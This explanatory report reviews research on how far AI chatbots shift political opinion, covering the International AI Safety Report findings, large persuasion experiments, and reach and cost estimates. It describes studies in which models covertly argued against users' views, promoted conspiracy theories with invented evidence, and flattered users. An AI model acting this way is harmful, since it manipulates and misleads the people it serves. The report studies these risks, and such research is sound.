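# How Much AI Persuasion and Manipulation Can Shift Public Opinion

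## What did the International AI Safety Report 2025 find about AI and public opinion?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write fluently on any political question at almost no cost. In the early 2020s, social scientists began to test whether people change their views after reading this text or arguing with a chatbot. Whether AI can shift the opinion of a whole country is a separate question, because the answer also depends on how many people see the text, how long they spend on it and what else they hear. Experiments suit the first question much better than the second, and the two are easy to confuse.

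The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) concluded that AI text could be as persuasive as human text in experiments, but that there was no scientific consensus on how this would affect public opinion. These findings appear in section 2.1.2, on the manipulation of public opinion. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, which was published in January 2025 and summarised existing research without recommending policies. Its 96 contributors included a panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD.

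### Terms and units

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, whether the content is true or false. Manipulation is narrower and means changing someone's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent. Section 2.1.2 has "manipulation" in its title, but the main experiments behind it measured whether opinions changed, which is persuasion.

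In an invented example of such a measurement, a city plans a tram line, and a researcher pays 2,000 residents a small fee to take part in a study. Half, chosen at random, read an AI-written article in favour of the tram. The other half, the control group, read about beekeeping. Everyone then rates their support for the tram from 0 to 100. The control group averages 50 and the tram readers 54, so the persuasive effect is 4 points. Without the control group, the researcher could not separate the article's effect from that of other events, such as a tram accident in the news that week. This is a survey experiment. A field experiment would randomise what people see during their normal use of a website or app.

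An average shift of four points could mean that every reader became slightly more favorable to the tram, or that one in ten moved by 40 points and the rest stayed put. It does not mean that 4% of readers changed sides. Some studies instead measure the share of people who agree with a statement. A four-point change in that share looks the same in a headline, but it represents four respondents in a hundred.

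Now suppose that a third group reads an article by a local journalist and also averages 54. The AI is then as persuasive as a human. But the same would be true if both groups had averaged 50.2, so a finding of equal persuasiveness doesn't show how much either writer shifts opinion.

It also leaves out exposure, meaning how many people receive the message and how long they attend to it. If the city has a million adults and 20,000 of them read the AI article, average support across the city rises by 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 points, assuming these readers react as the participants did and do not spread the argument further. Doubling the article's persuasiveness would raise that to 0.16 points, while reaching ten times as many people would raise it from 0.08 to 0.8. Any of these gains would then shrink over the following weeks or months, because only a share of the effect persists.

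Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) made the same point in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, using terms from the political scientist John Zaller. A voter must receive a message before accepting it, and they observed that almost all research on AI and political persuasion starts with acceptance.

### Cheap, fluent and as persuasive as people

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, AI largely removes the trade-off propagandists faced between the quality and quantity of their texts, because its output is very cheap and readers often cannot tell it from human writing. People also overestimate their ability to tell the two apart. One cost analysis estimated that reliable models could cut content costs by up to 70%.

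This is the best-supported claim in the section, though it holds better for short texts than for live exchanges. In one experiment in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), 94% of those who read an AI message attributed it to a human author. But in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), about three in four people who debated GPT-4 recognised that their opponent was a machine.

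The report's second claim was that AI text can be as persuasive as human text, at least in experiments. The report cited studies by Bai, Goldstein, Hackenburg, Matz, Salvi, Costello and their colleagues, some of them still in preprint. Two of these studies show the range of things "persuasive" can mean.

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared six real propaganda articles with articles that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote on the same topics. Journalists or researchers had traced the original six to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. In December 2021, the team asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with the articles' main claims, for instance that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. Each person answered on four topics without reading anything and on two after reading an article. Agreement was 24.4%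 without an article, 47.4% after the original propaganda and 43.5% after GPT-3's version. When a human reader removed the two of 18 AI articles that failed to make the intended claim, the AI figure rose to 45.6%, statistically indistinguishable from the figure for the original propaganda.

Those effects are large, but the conditions favoured them. Most respondents presumably had no settled view on Saudi funding for the wall, and they answered just after reading an article that asserted it.

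Bai and colleagues tested more familiar subjects. In three experiments in late 2022, 4,829 Americans rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message. Relative to the control group, AI messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.62 points, and messages by ordinary people raised it by 3.36. For an assault weapons ban, the increases were 1.81 and 2.35 points. AI roughly matched humans in both studies, but the effect was 19 points in one and 2 to 4 in the other, so knowing that AI is "as persuasive as humans" isn't enough to know how much it shifts opinion. The two effects can't be compared exactly because Goldstein and colleagues counted people who agreed, while Bai and colleagues averaged positions on a scale.

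Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another participant. They assigned each person a side and measured their agreement with the proposition before and after about ten minutes of argument. When GPT-4 had no personal information about the participant, it performed similarly to human opponents. In both conditions, though, people tended to finish more attached to the side they had just defended, so on average neither opponent persuaded them.

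Bengio and colleagues also concluded from this study that people were more likely to be persuaded when the AI had personal information of the kind found on social media. When GPT-4 had details such as the participant's age, gender and politics, the odds of greater agreement were 81% higher than with human debaters. But the claim depends on comparing GPT-4 with and without those details. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported a calculation error in that comparison in *Author Correction*. The corrected difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.07, originally reported as 0.04). The estimated advantage is still sizeable, so the study leaves the value of personal data open, but it no longer supports the claim in the 2025 report.

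The broader claim that AI is about as persuasive as humans has held up better. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, including the three above, with 17,422 participants in total. The average gap between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how spread out opinions are), which is indistinguishable from zero. Results varied considerably between studies, and the models tested ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now well behind the most capable models.

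### No consensus on the impact

The *International AI Safety Report* had much less evidence about effects on society than about effects in experiments. Bengio and colleagues cited a systematic review of fake news research by Miró-Llinares and Aguerri, in which only eight of 99 studies tried to measure direct effects. Those eight generally found that fake news spread little and was consumed mainly by particular groups of users. This counts against the idea that fake news swings elections, but, as Bengio and colleagues added, it does not prove that people are hard to manipulate.

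The International AI Safety Report 2025 described the path from a manipulator's intention to an effect on society as a series of stages. The evidence that AI can produce the content is strong, but the evidence gets weaker at each later stage. The report attributed this to gaps in research, not to proof that campaigns fail. "No consensus" therefore reflected a shortage of measurements more than disagreement among good ones.

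The interim report of May 2024 took a similar position under the heading of disinformation. It said that AI messages could somewhat sway readers, that the impact of disinformation campaigns was disputed, and that there was only limited evidence for tailoring messages to individuals. It was more cautious about tailoring than the January 2025 report, and the 2026 correction supports that caution. The interim report also cited an experiment in which three rounds of dialogue with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 15–20% for up to two months, and it said conversational AI might prove very powerful. The January 2025 report made a weaker claim about conversation, saying only that effects could be durable.

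### The distribution bottleneck

The most specific reason to doubt a large impact concerns influence operations, which are organised and usually covert attempts to shape opinion, often through fake accounts. According to the distribution bottleneck view, the difficulty of reaching an audience holds these campaigns back, not a lack of convincing content.

The 2025 report's source for this was *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), an essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who both also contributed to the report. The essay argues that putting false content into people's feeds costs far more than making it, and that AI cuts only the cost of making it. Its main example is a hoax image of an explosion near the Pentagon. The image was crude, with fence bars that blurred together, and the local fire department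 soon debunked it, but it still caused a brief panic and even affected the stock market. Kapoor and Narayanan attributed this to the hoaxer's Twitter verification badge, which made the account look like a news organisation, and to the verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers that shared the image. An old photograph of a bombing, spread the same way, could have had the same effect.

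One hoax shows that poor content with good reach can work, but better content might still help. AI might also make reach cheaper in at least two ways. Goldstein and colleagues pointed out that a propagandist who saves money on writing can spend it on fake accounts and plausible news sites, and that many differently worded versions of one story are harder to detect. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay itself notes that on platforms such as TikTok, an algorithm selects what people see, largely regardless of who made it, so a synthetic video that holds attention can reach millions. Bengio and colleagues raised a similar worry about algorithms that favour engagement over accuracy, while noting that moderation and labelling are often fairly effective at limiting reach. Where engaging content attracts its own audience, content quality and distribution are not separate costs.

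Bengio and colleagues also cited one new result on how false content spreads. In *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024) showed 988 Americans twenty false statements about COVID-19, ten written by people and ten by GPT-4. Participants rated GPT-4's statements about 20% less accurate, yet were willing to share roughly 12% of either kind. The 2025 report concluded from this that fabricated content can easily go viral, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The experiment doesn't establish that, because participants only said what they would share and didn't post anything. Equal willingness to share also doesn't show that either kind would spread widely, which is the same parity problem that arises with belief.

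### Limits of detection

The International AI Safety Report 2025 found that detection offers only partial protection. Software that looks for statistical oddities in text is often easy to evade, and in one test, seven detectors tended to mistake the work of non-native English writers for AI output. Watermarks, which are hidden signatures in AI output, stop careless users but not moderately skilled ones. Kapoor and Narayanan explained that because many capable models are openly available, a user can switch off the watermark or have an unmarked model rephrase a marked text.

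How much this matters depends partly on what limits a propaganda campaign. Goldstein and colleagues noted that platforms can pursue the fake accounts that deliver propaganda without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it. Detection matters more for what researchers call the liar's dividend, a harm that requires no persuasion. If people come to distrust everything they see, a politician can dismiss genuine evidence as AI-made.

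### What the 2026 edition changed

The next edition, in 2026, renamed the section "Influence and manipulation". The section covers any AI output that changes what people believe or do, including output that nobody designed to manipulate. Its contributors were firmer about the experimental findings, saying that AI was at least as effective as non-expert humans and could match experts in writing static text. They tabulated seven experiments, six of which measured beliefs or opinions and found shifts of 9 to 21 percentage points. The top figure is Goldstein and colleagues' result after a human had filtered the AI articles; without filtering, it is 19. Four of the seven had no human comparison, so they measure the size of AI's effect but not whether it matches that of humans.

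The International AI Safety Report 2025 also gave new weight to two other routes to influence. One is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Developers can encourage it by accident if they reward answers that users like during post-training, which follows a model's initial training on text. The other is long and personal use. People who talk to an AI system for longer and more intimately are more likely to find its output persuasive. ChatGPT's weekly users had meanwhile grown from 200 million to 700 million in a year.

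The distribution argument doesn't fit either route well. A popular chatbot already has an audience that returns by choice. Reach is therefore much less of an obstacle for a company that runs one, or for anyone able to influence its answers, than for a propagandist who has to find an audience.

The 2026 edition added little on manipulation at scale. It reported that AI companies investigating influence operations had found few signs that people shared the operations' content widely, and that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classed as AI-generated. It also said that influence might be harder outside the laboratory because distribution is expensive, people have more to lose by being wrong, and they hear competing views.

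The International AI Safety Report 2025 also lists gaps in the research. Researchers still do not know how AI manipulation works, or whether AI can instil false beliefs as readily as true ones. Too few studies have tested how long the effects last under realistic conditions, or what role is played by the systems that distribute content, such as social media platforms. Ethical constraints limit some of this research, because a fully realistic test would mean manipulating people without their consent.

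## How far do AI systems move opinions in experiments, and why?

Experiments published since the January 2025 report are much larger than the ones it relied on, and most of them test conversations instead of single messages. In these studies, about ten minutes of text chat with an AI model moves people's views on a policy by roughly 10 points on a 0–100 scale, and the most persuasive versions move them by 13 to 16 points. Opinions of famous presidential candidates move less. Most of the shift disappears over the following months.

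### Conversation, post-training and prompts

The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. In three survey experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven, or about nine minutes.

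A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions 6.1 points, while a conversation with GPT-4o moved them about 9. For GPT-4.5 the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. One month later, 36–42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interaction was not clearly more persuasive than a generic message, but its sample was smaller, and a small sample can easily miss a three-point gap.

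Larger models were modestly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size but had different post-training differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute.

Post-training aimed directly at persuasion also made models more persuasive, by as much as 51%. The researchers trained a second model to predict how far each of at least 12 draft replies would shift the participant, and the chatbot sent the reply with the largest predicted shift. For open models, which anyone can download and modify, this added 2.3 points to a base of 7.3. It made a small Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar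 for the choice to matter much.

Giving the model a participant's initial views, and in some versions their age, gender and politics, made it only slightly more persuasive, adding 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. This estimate is far more precise than the one from Salvi and colleagues' debates.

Instructions mattered more. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6, a gain of 27%. Two techniques that campaigners favour did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. The researchers estimated that combining the best model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among those who disagreed at the start.

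### Elections in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same month. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans exchanged messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The team ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

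*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that in the US, support for the candidate the chatbot favoured rose by 2–3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the increase remained after a month. People who opposed the candidate moved more than supporters did. For instance, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reported that about one in ten respondents in those two countries changed their stated voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the US.

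A plausible reason for the gap is that Americans had little left to learn about Trump and Harris by late 2024. The same team's experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs fits this explanation. Few voters are likely to have had long-settled views on it, and the effect reached double digits.

Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. Although even the US result looks large beside that estimate, the two aren't directly comparable, because the US result is measured in points on a scale rather than votes and the advertising estimate comes from different studies with different participants. A fair comparison would test AI and advertising in the same experiment.

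### AI against debaters and canvassers

This evidence leaves open whether a skilled human could do as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this by paying elite debaters and professional canvassers to persuade people, then comparing them with commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm, earned £140 an hour and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. Participants chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human.

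| Persuader | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public (132) | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament (87) | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching (43) | 9.7 |
| AI models | 13 to 14 |

The AI figure is a range because it depends on which experiments go into the average. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans. No individual human did reliably better than the AI average.

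The setting favored the AI systems because canvassers, who normally speak to people, had to type. The platform also blocked pasting and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, which Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge may have slowed them down. The results therefore apply to text chat between strangers, and a trusted friend or a good speaker might do better.

Another experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to give away real money, though only in small sums. After talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser, 2,547 people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

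In September 2026 the researchers recontacted all the participants. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their views, 5 to 10 months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The conversation also no longer had a detectable effect on donations when participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. To use the full effect, a campaign would have to reach voters shortly before they voted, or keep talking to them. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

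### Why earlier studies found parity

The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues found almost no average gap between AI and human persuaders, in contrast to the AI lead of 4 to 8 points. The age of the models explains part of the difference, since the search for studies ended in May 2025 and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Format matters too, because seven of the 12 compared single messages, most of them under 200 words. Being able to write 300 words in a second doesn't help a model when each side submits one short text.

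The topics also differed. Four comparisons concerned health, including vaccination messages and persuasive stories, and one used a quiz in which persuaders tried to steer people's answers. Hölbling and colleagues observed that human writing in these studies tended to be more vivid and emotional, while AI text relied more on reasoning and information. The AI style is probably better suited to policy arguments than to stories. They also tried to separate the three factors statistically, but the result is weak evidence because the analysis fits five coefficients to 12 data points. It also implies that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models with format and topic held constant, which is hard to believe.

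Format cannot be the whole explanation. Salvi and colleagues' debates and the conversations in the 2025 study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues were all live, yet neither study found a clear lead for AI without personal data. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) is the best check on the role of the model, since it largely repeats the 2025 set-up with newer systems. In two experiments with 19,145 participants, seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI argued about the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. Conversations raised the share of people who supported cheaper tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video. The 2025 study had found no significant difference between AI and such videos.

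Here both effects are in the same units and, for immigration, come from the same experiment. The comparison is still uneven, because the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the median conversation ran to seven turns and included more than 600 words from the chatbot. Part of the AI's advantage may be that people paid attention to it for longer.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is persuasive because it supplies more information. In the *Science* study, the prompts that produced the most fact-checkable claims were also the most persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

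That is only a correlation, so the 2026 study tried to remove the advantage. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds for each, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers held one group of AI conversations to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI's lead over coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned fell the most, while ratings of how well it understood them fell about half as much.

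Coaching the humans worked less well. Over two four-hour sessions, debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims, but their 1-point gain in persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

The test shows that AI needs fast or long replies to beat the best humans, but not which of the two matters, because the researchers limited both at once. It also doesn't prove that the claims are what persuade people. A rise of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that coached debaters made fewer than five per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as a slowed-down AI that made 12. Hackenburg and colleagues note that long, rapid replies might also work by leaving people less time to think of objections.

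Chen and colleagues reused the information prompt from the *Science* study and found no overall benefit. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations that relied heavily on sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Those that urged the participant to act, for example by calling a representative, were much more persuasive, but this may be because a chatbot is more likely to suggest action to someone who already agrees. The volume of information still looks like a strong explanation for the models and prompts that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, but a weaker one as a general rule.

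### Does truth limit persuasion?

In the *Science* study, the most persuasive set-ups were the least accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in only 62% of its claims under the information prompt and 78% under the others. In the set-ups designed for maximum persuasion, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Lin and colleagues instructed their chatbots to stay factual, but the chatbots still made errors, and in all three countries those supporting right-wing candidates made more of them.

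The errors appear to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the source of the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. But participants did not seem to penalize false claims either. In the 2026 experiments, their suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

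In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued either for it or against it. With a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracies just as readily, and its effects were about the same size.

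In the next experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against a theory still lowered belief by 11 points, but its arguments for one now raised belief by only 4.6 points. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, the model failed to do so, often arguing against it as it laid out the facts. The remaining increase in belief came largely from true statements given without their context, which would mostly hold up if a fact-checker examined each sentence separately.

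Results varied widely among newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when researchers asked them to and let them invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the opposite case, and belief fell by 14 points. False claims were less persuasive there only because of how GPT-5.2 behaved, since participants gave false arguments about as much weight as true ones.

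In some of Costello and colleagues' other results, the truth had an advantage. A follow-up chat that corrected the false claims reduced belief to below its starting level, although it came straight after the first conversation, and a real audience might never see a correction. Arguing against a theory also produced more large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it promoted the theory. The share who said they would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it. When the AI argued in favour, that share rose by no more than 9 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

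### Are participants telling researchers what they want to hear?

Participants in all these experiments can guess fairly easily which answer would please the researchers. After ten minutes with a polite and well-informed conversation partner, they might change their answer a little out of courtesy. Researchers call this a demand effect.

Costello and colleagues argue that participants' desire to please the researchers cannot explain the study's results, because participants would then have tried to please them on the sharing question as well as the belief question. This is not conclusive, because someone who is happy to endorse a conspiracy theory in a private survey could be embarrassed to endorse it in public.

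Comparisons between persuaders are more convincing. The slowed-down AI and the ordinary AI argued equally openly for the same answer, but their effects differed by 4.2 points. Courtesy could explain the pattern that Lin and colleagues found only if it were much stronger in Canada and Poland than in the US. The donations are also evidence against the objection, but a person can give a few pence to be agreeable. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that, according to earlier experiments with petitions, effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated.

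Hackenburg and colleagues add that an answer given merely out of politeness should not last for months. The follow-up supports this argument only for the 1.9 points of the effect that remained (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), which are the hardest to attribute to politeness. The other 11 points could have been real changes of mind that faded, or partly politeness from the start, and a later survey cannot show which.

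## How much of the effect survives when people are not paid to listen?

Researchers paid most of the people in these experiments to take part, so nearly all of them heard the AI out. A campaign has to find people who will do that for nothing. How far it moves the group it targets depends on three numbers multiplied together:

average shift = share who engage × effect on those who engage × share of the effect that persists

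A survey experiment can measure the second number well, and the third if researchers contact participants again. It reveals almost nothing about the first.

### Texting a million voters

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts texted voters it had identified as undecided. An AI assistant offered to answer their questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received the texts and over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%.

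In the June 2026 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who talked to an AI shifted by 12.9 points at first and 1.9 points 5 to 10 months later. If everyone who replied to the texts shifted as much, the average shift among everyone who received a text would be 0.009 × 12.9, or about 0.12 points, falling to about 0.02 points after 5 to 10 months. These points measure agreement, not votes. Taylor won easily, but we can't tell from her margin what effect the texts had.

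Most of the assumptions in this calculation inflate the AI's effect. It counts a person who sent one irritated reply as if they had talked with the AI for 15 minutes. It also uses an effect measured on policy opinions, although chatbots moved Americans' views of presidential candidates much less. But it leaves out people who read the text without replying, and anyone the repliers went on to persuade.

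The reply rate is uncertain. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, says that 5–10% of people respond. He also says that his firm sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per 100 texts. Both could be true if the firm texts each person several times or doesn't count a one-word reply as a conversation. At a 10% reply rate, the immediate shift would be 1.3 points, which a campaign would be very pleased with. But Santalucia adds that only 10–20% of those who engage exchange ten or more texts. If the same was true in Wisconsin, only 1,000 to 2,000 people had conversations anything like those in the experiments, and they added about 0.02 points to the average.

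The share of people who listen matters so much because it varies far more than persuasiveness does, from nearly everyone in a paid survey to fewer than one in a hundred people who get a text. *For digital mass persuasion, exposure matters more than persuasiveness*, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, draws the same conclusion.

At a 1% reply rate, AI persuasion would shift opinion by 0.12 points, which no ordinary opinion poll could detect. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible in the real world, and he finds no evidence that they are. With a shift this small, the lack of visible effects is compatible with AI being just as persuasive in a private conversation as the experiments suggest.

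### What attention costs

Chen and colleagues had found AI conversations and campaign-style videos about equally persuasive in surveys. In 2025, they tried to estimate what each would cost a campaign that had to find its own audience.

Twelve academics and campaign practitioners estimated how much of the videos' survey effect would survive if the videos ran as YouTube ads that viewers couldn't skip. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. These are informed guesses, and the experts weren't asked about chatbots.

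For AI, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting users to chat with a bot, then ran a second set offering $1 for a conversation. They also worked out the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, which supplies paid survey participants. They divided the cost of each conversation by 5 percentage points, roughly what remained of the survey effect a month later.

| Method | Share of survey effect assumed to survive | Cost per persuaded voter |
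|---|---|---|
| AI chat, through Meta ads | 100% | $74 |
| AI chat, through Meta ads offering $1 | 100% | $53 |
| AI chat, through Prolific | 100% | $48 |
| YouTube ad, lowest expert estimate | 1% | $100 |
| YouTube ad, median expert estimate | 14% | about $7 |

In Chen and colleagues' main comparison, AI costs $48–$74 and ordinary methods cost $100. The ranking reverses when the cost of advertising is recalculated with the median expert's answer, as shown in the last row of the table. Advertising becomes cheaper than every AI option once slightly more than 2% of its survey effect survives, and most of the experts presumably expected more than that. Chen and colleagues also priced advertising at $50 per thousand views, which practitioners had reported from the 2024 election, while Google's own figures were $2.70 to $8.10.

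They had chosen the lowest estimate because real campaigns often have minimal effects, and they acknowledged that assuming no loss for the chatbot could overstate its efficacy. If AI conversations also kept only 14% of their effect, the cost would be roughly $340 to $530 per person. That is probably too high, since someone who taps on an advertisement to argue with a chatbot has chosen to take part. Conversations with newer models also had a larger effect, raising support for the tuition policy by 20 percentage points in the 2026 follow-up, compared with about 13 in the first study. A gain of that size would cut AI's cost per person by about a third, which would still leave it well above $7.

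"Persuaded voter" is also a loose term here. The 5-point increase was in the share of people who thought illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Nobody measured whether those people voted differently.

Each conversation with an unpaid participant recruited through Meta advertisements cost $3.68. About 5 cents of that went to running the model and the rest to getting people's attention, so a free model would have lowered the cost by little more than 1%.

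Cost isn't the only constraint, because few people respond even when offered money. The advertisement offering $1 reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages, about the same as the reply rate in Wisconsin. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would yield 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people, or 0.04% of those who saw it. They thought even this might be an upper bound, because people respond more readily to a university than to most other senders.

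### Will people keep replying?

Campaigns are now buying far more of these conversations. The software company behind the Wisconsin assistant, Convos, told Javaid that it had worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had about half that many. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but whose campaign used chatbots to text voters. These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, so campaigns are no longer limited by the supply of persuaders.

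Voters' patience might limit how many people AI can persuade by text. One woman in Cleveland told Javaid that she got up to five political texts a day and was "super, super annoyed" by them. Jessica Alter, who chairs a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital campaigning, said that texting worked until campaigns overused it. If AI makes each conversation nearly free, campaigns have a reason to send more texts, and reply rates could fall for everyone.

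People may also object to the practice itself. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most persuasion research does not examine whether people consider this kind of outreach legitimate. A campaign could persuade the few who reply and put off some of the many who don't, and the Wisconsin calculation would not count the second group. The companies selling the service told Javaid that their clients are reluctant to say publicly that they use it.

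North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. This probably won't make the conversations less persuasive, because Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot had the same effect on participants who were told it was a human as on those who were told it was an AI. But those participants were already in the conversation, and disclosure could still reduce the number of people who start one.

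### When the audience is already there

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience, so in principle it could try to shift its users' opinions for months without their noticing. Joshua Kalla, a political scientist at Yale and one of Chen's co-authors, tested this in a field experiment.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. In this report's terms, the first group's treatment was manipulation and the third group's was persuasion.

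Eight weeks of covert arguing moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, the shift was 1 percentage point for the covert arguing and 21 for the open conversation.

The open conversation showed that people in the experiment could change their minds about this policy, so stubborn participants or a badly chosen topic can't explain why the covert version did so little. Two other explanations remain. People may rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, which would give a covert one few chances to argue. Or a point slipped into an answer about something else may be less persuasive than a sustained argument. If the first explanation is right, a company could create more chances by having its chatbot raise the subject unprompted, though users would then be more likely to notice.

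Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The study is the best available evidence on covert persuasion on one topic over two months, and it makes an effect close to the survey figures very unlikely. It is less informative about small effects. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about ±0.09 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow it. The true effect could plausibly be zero, or it could be two or three times the estimate.

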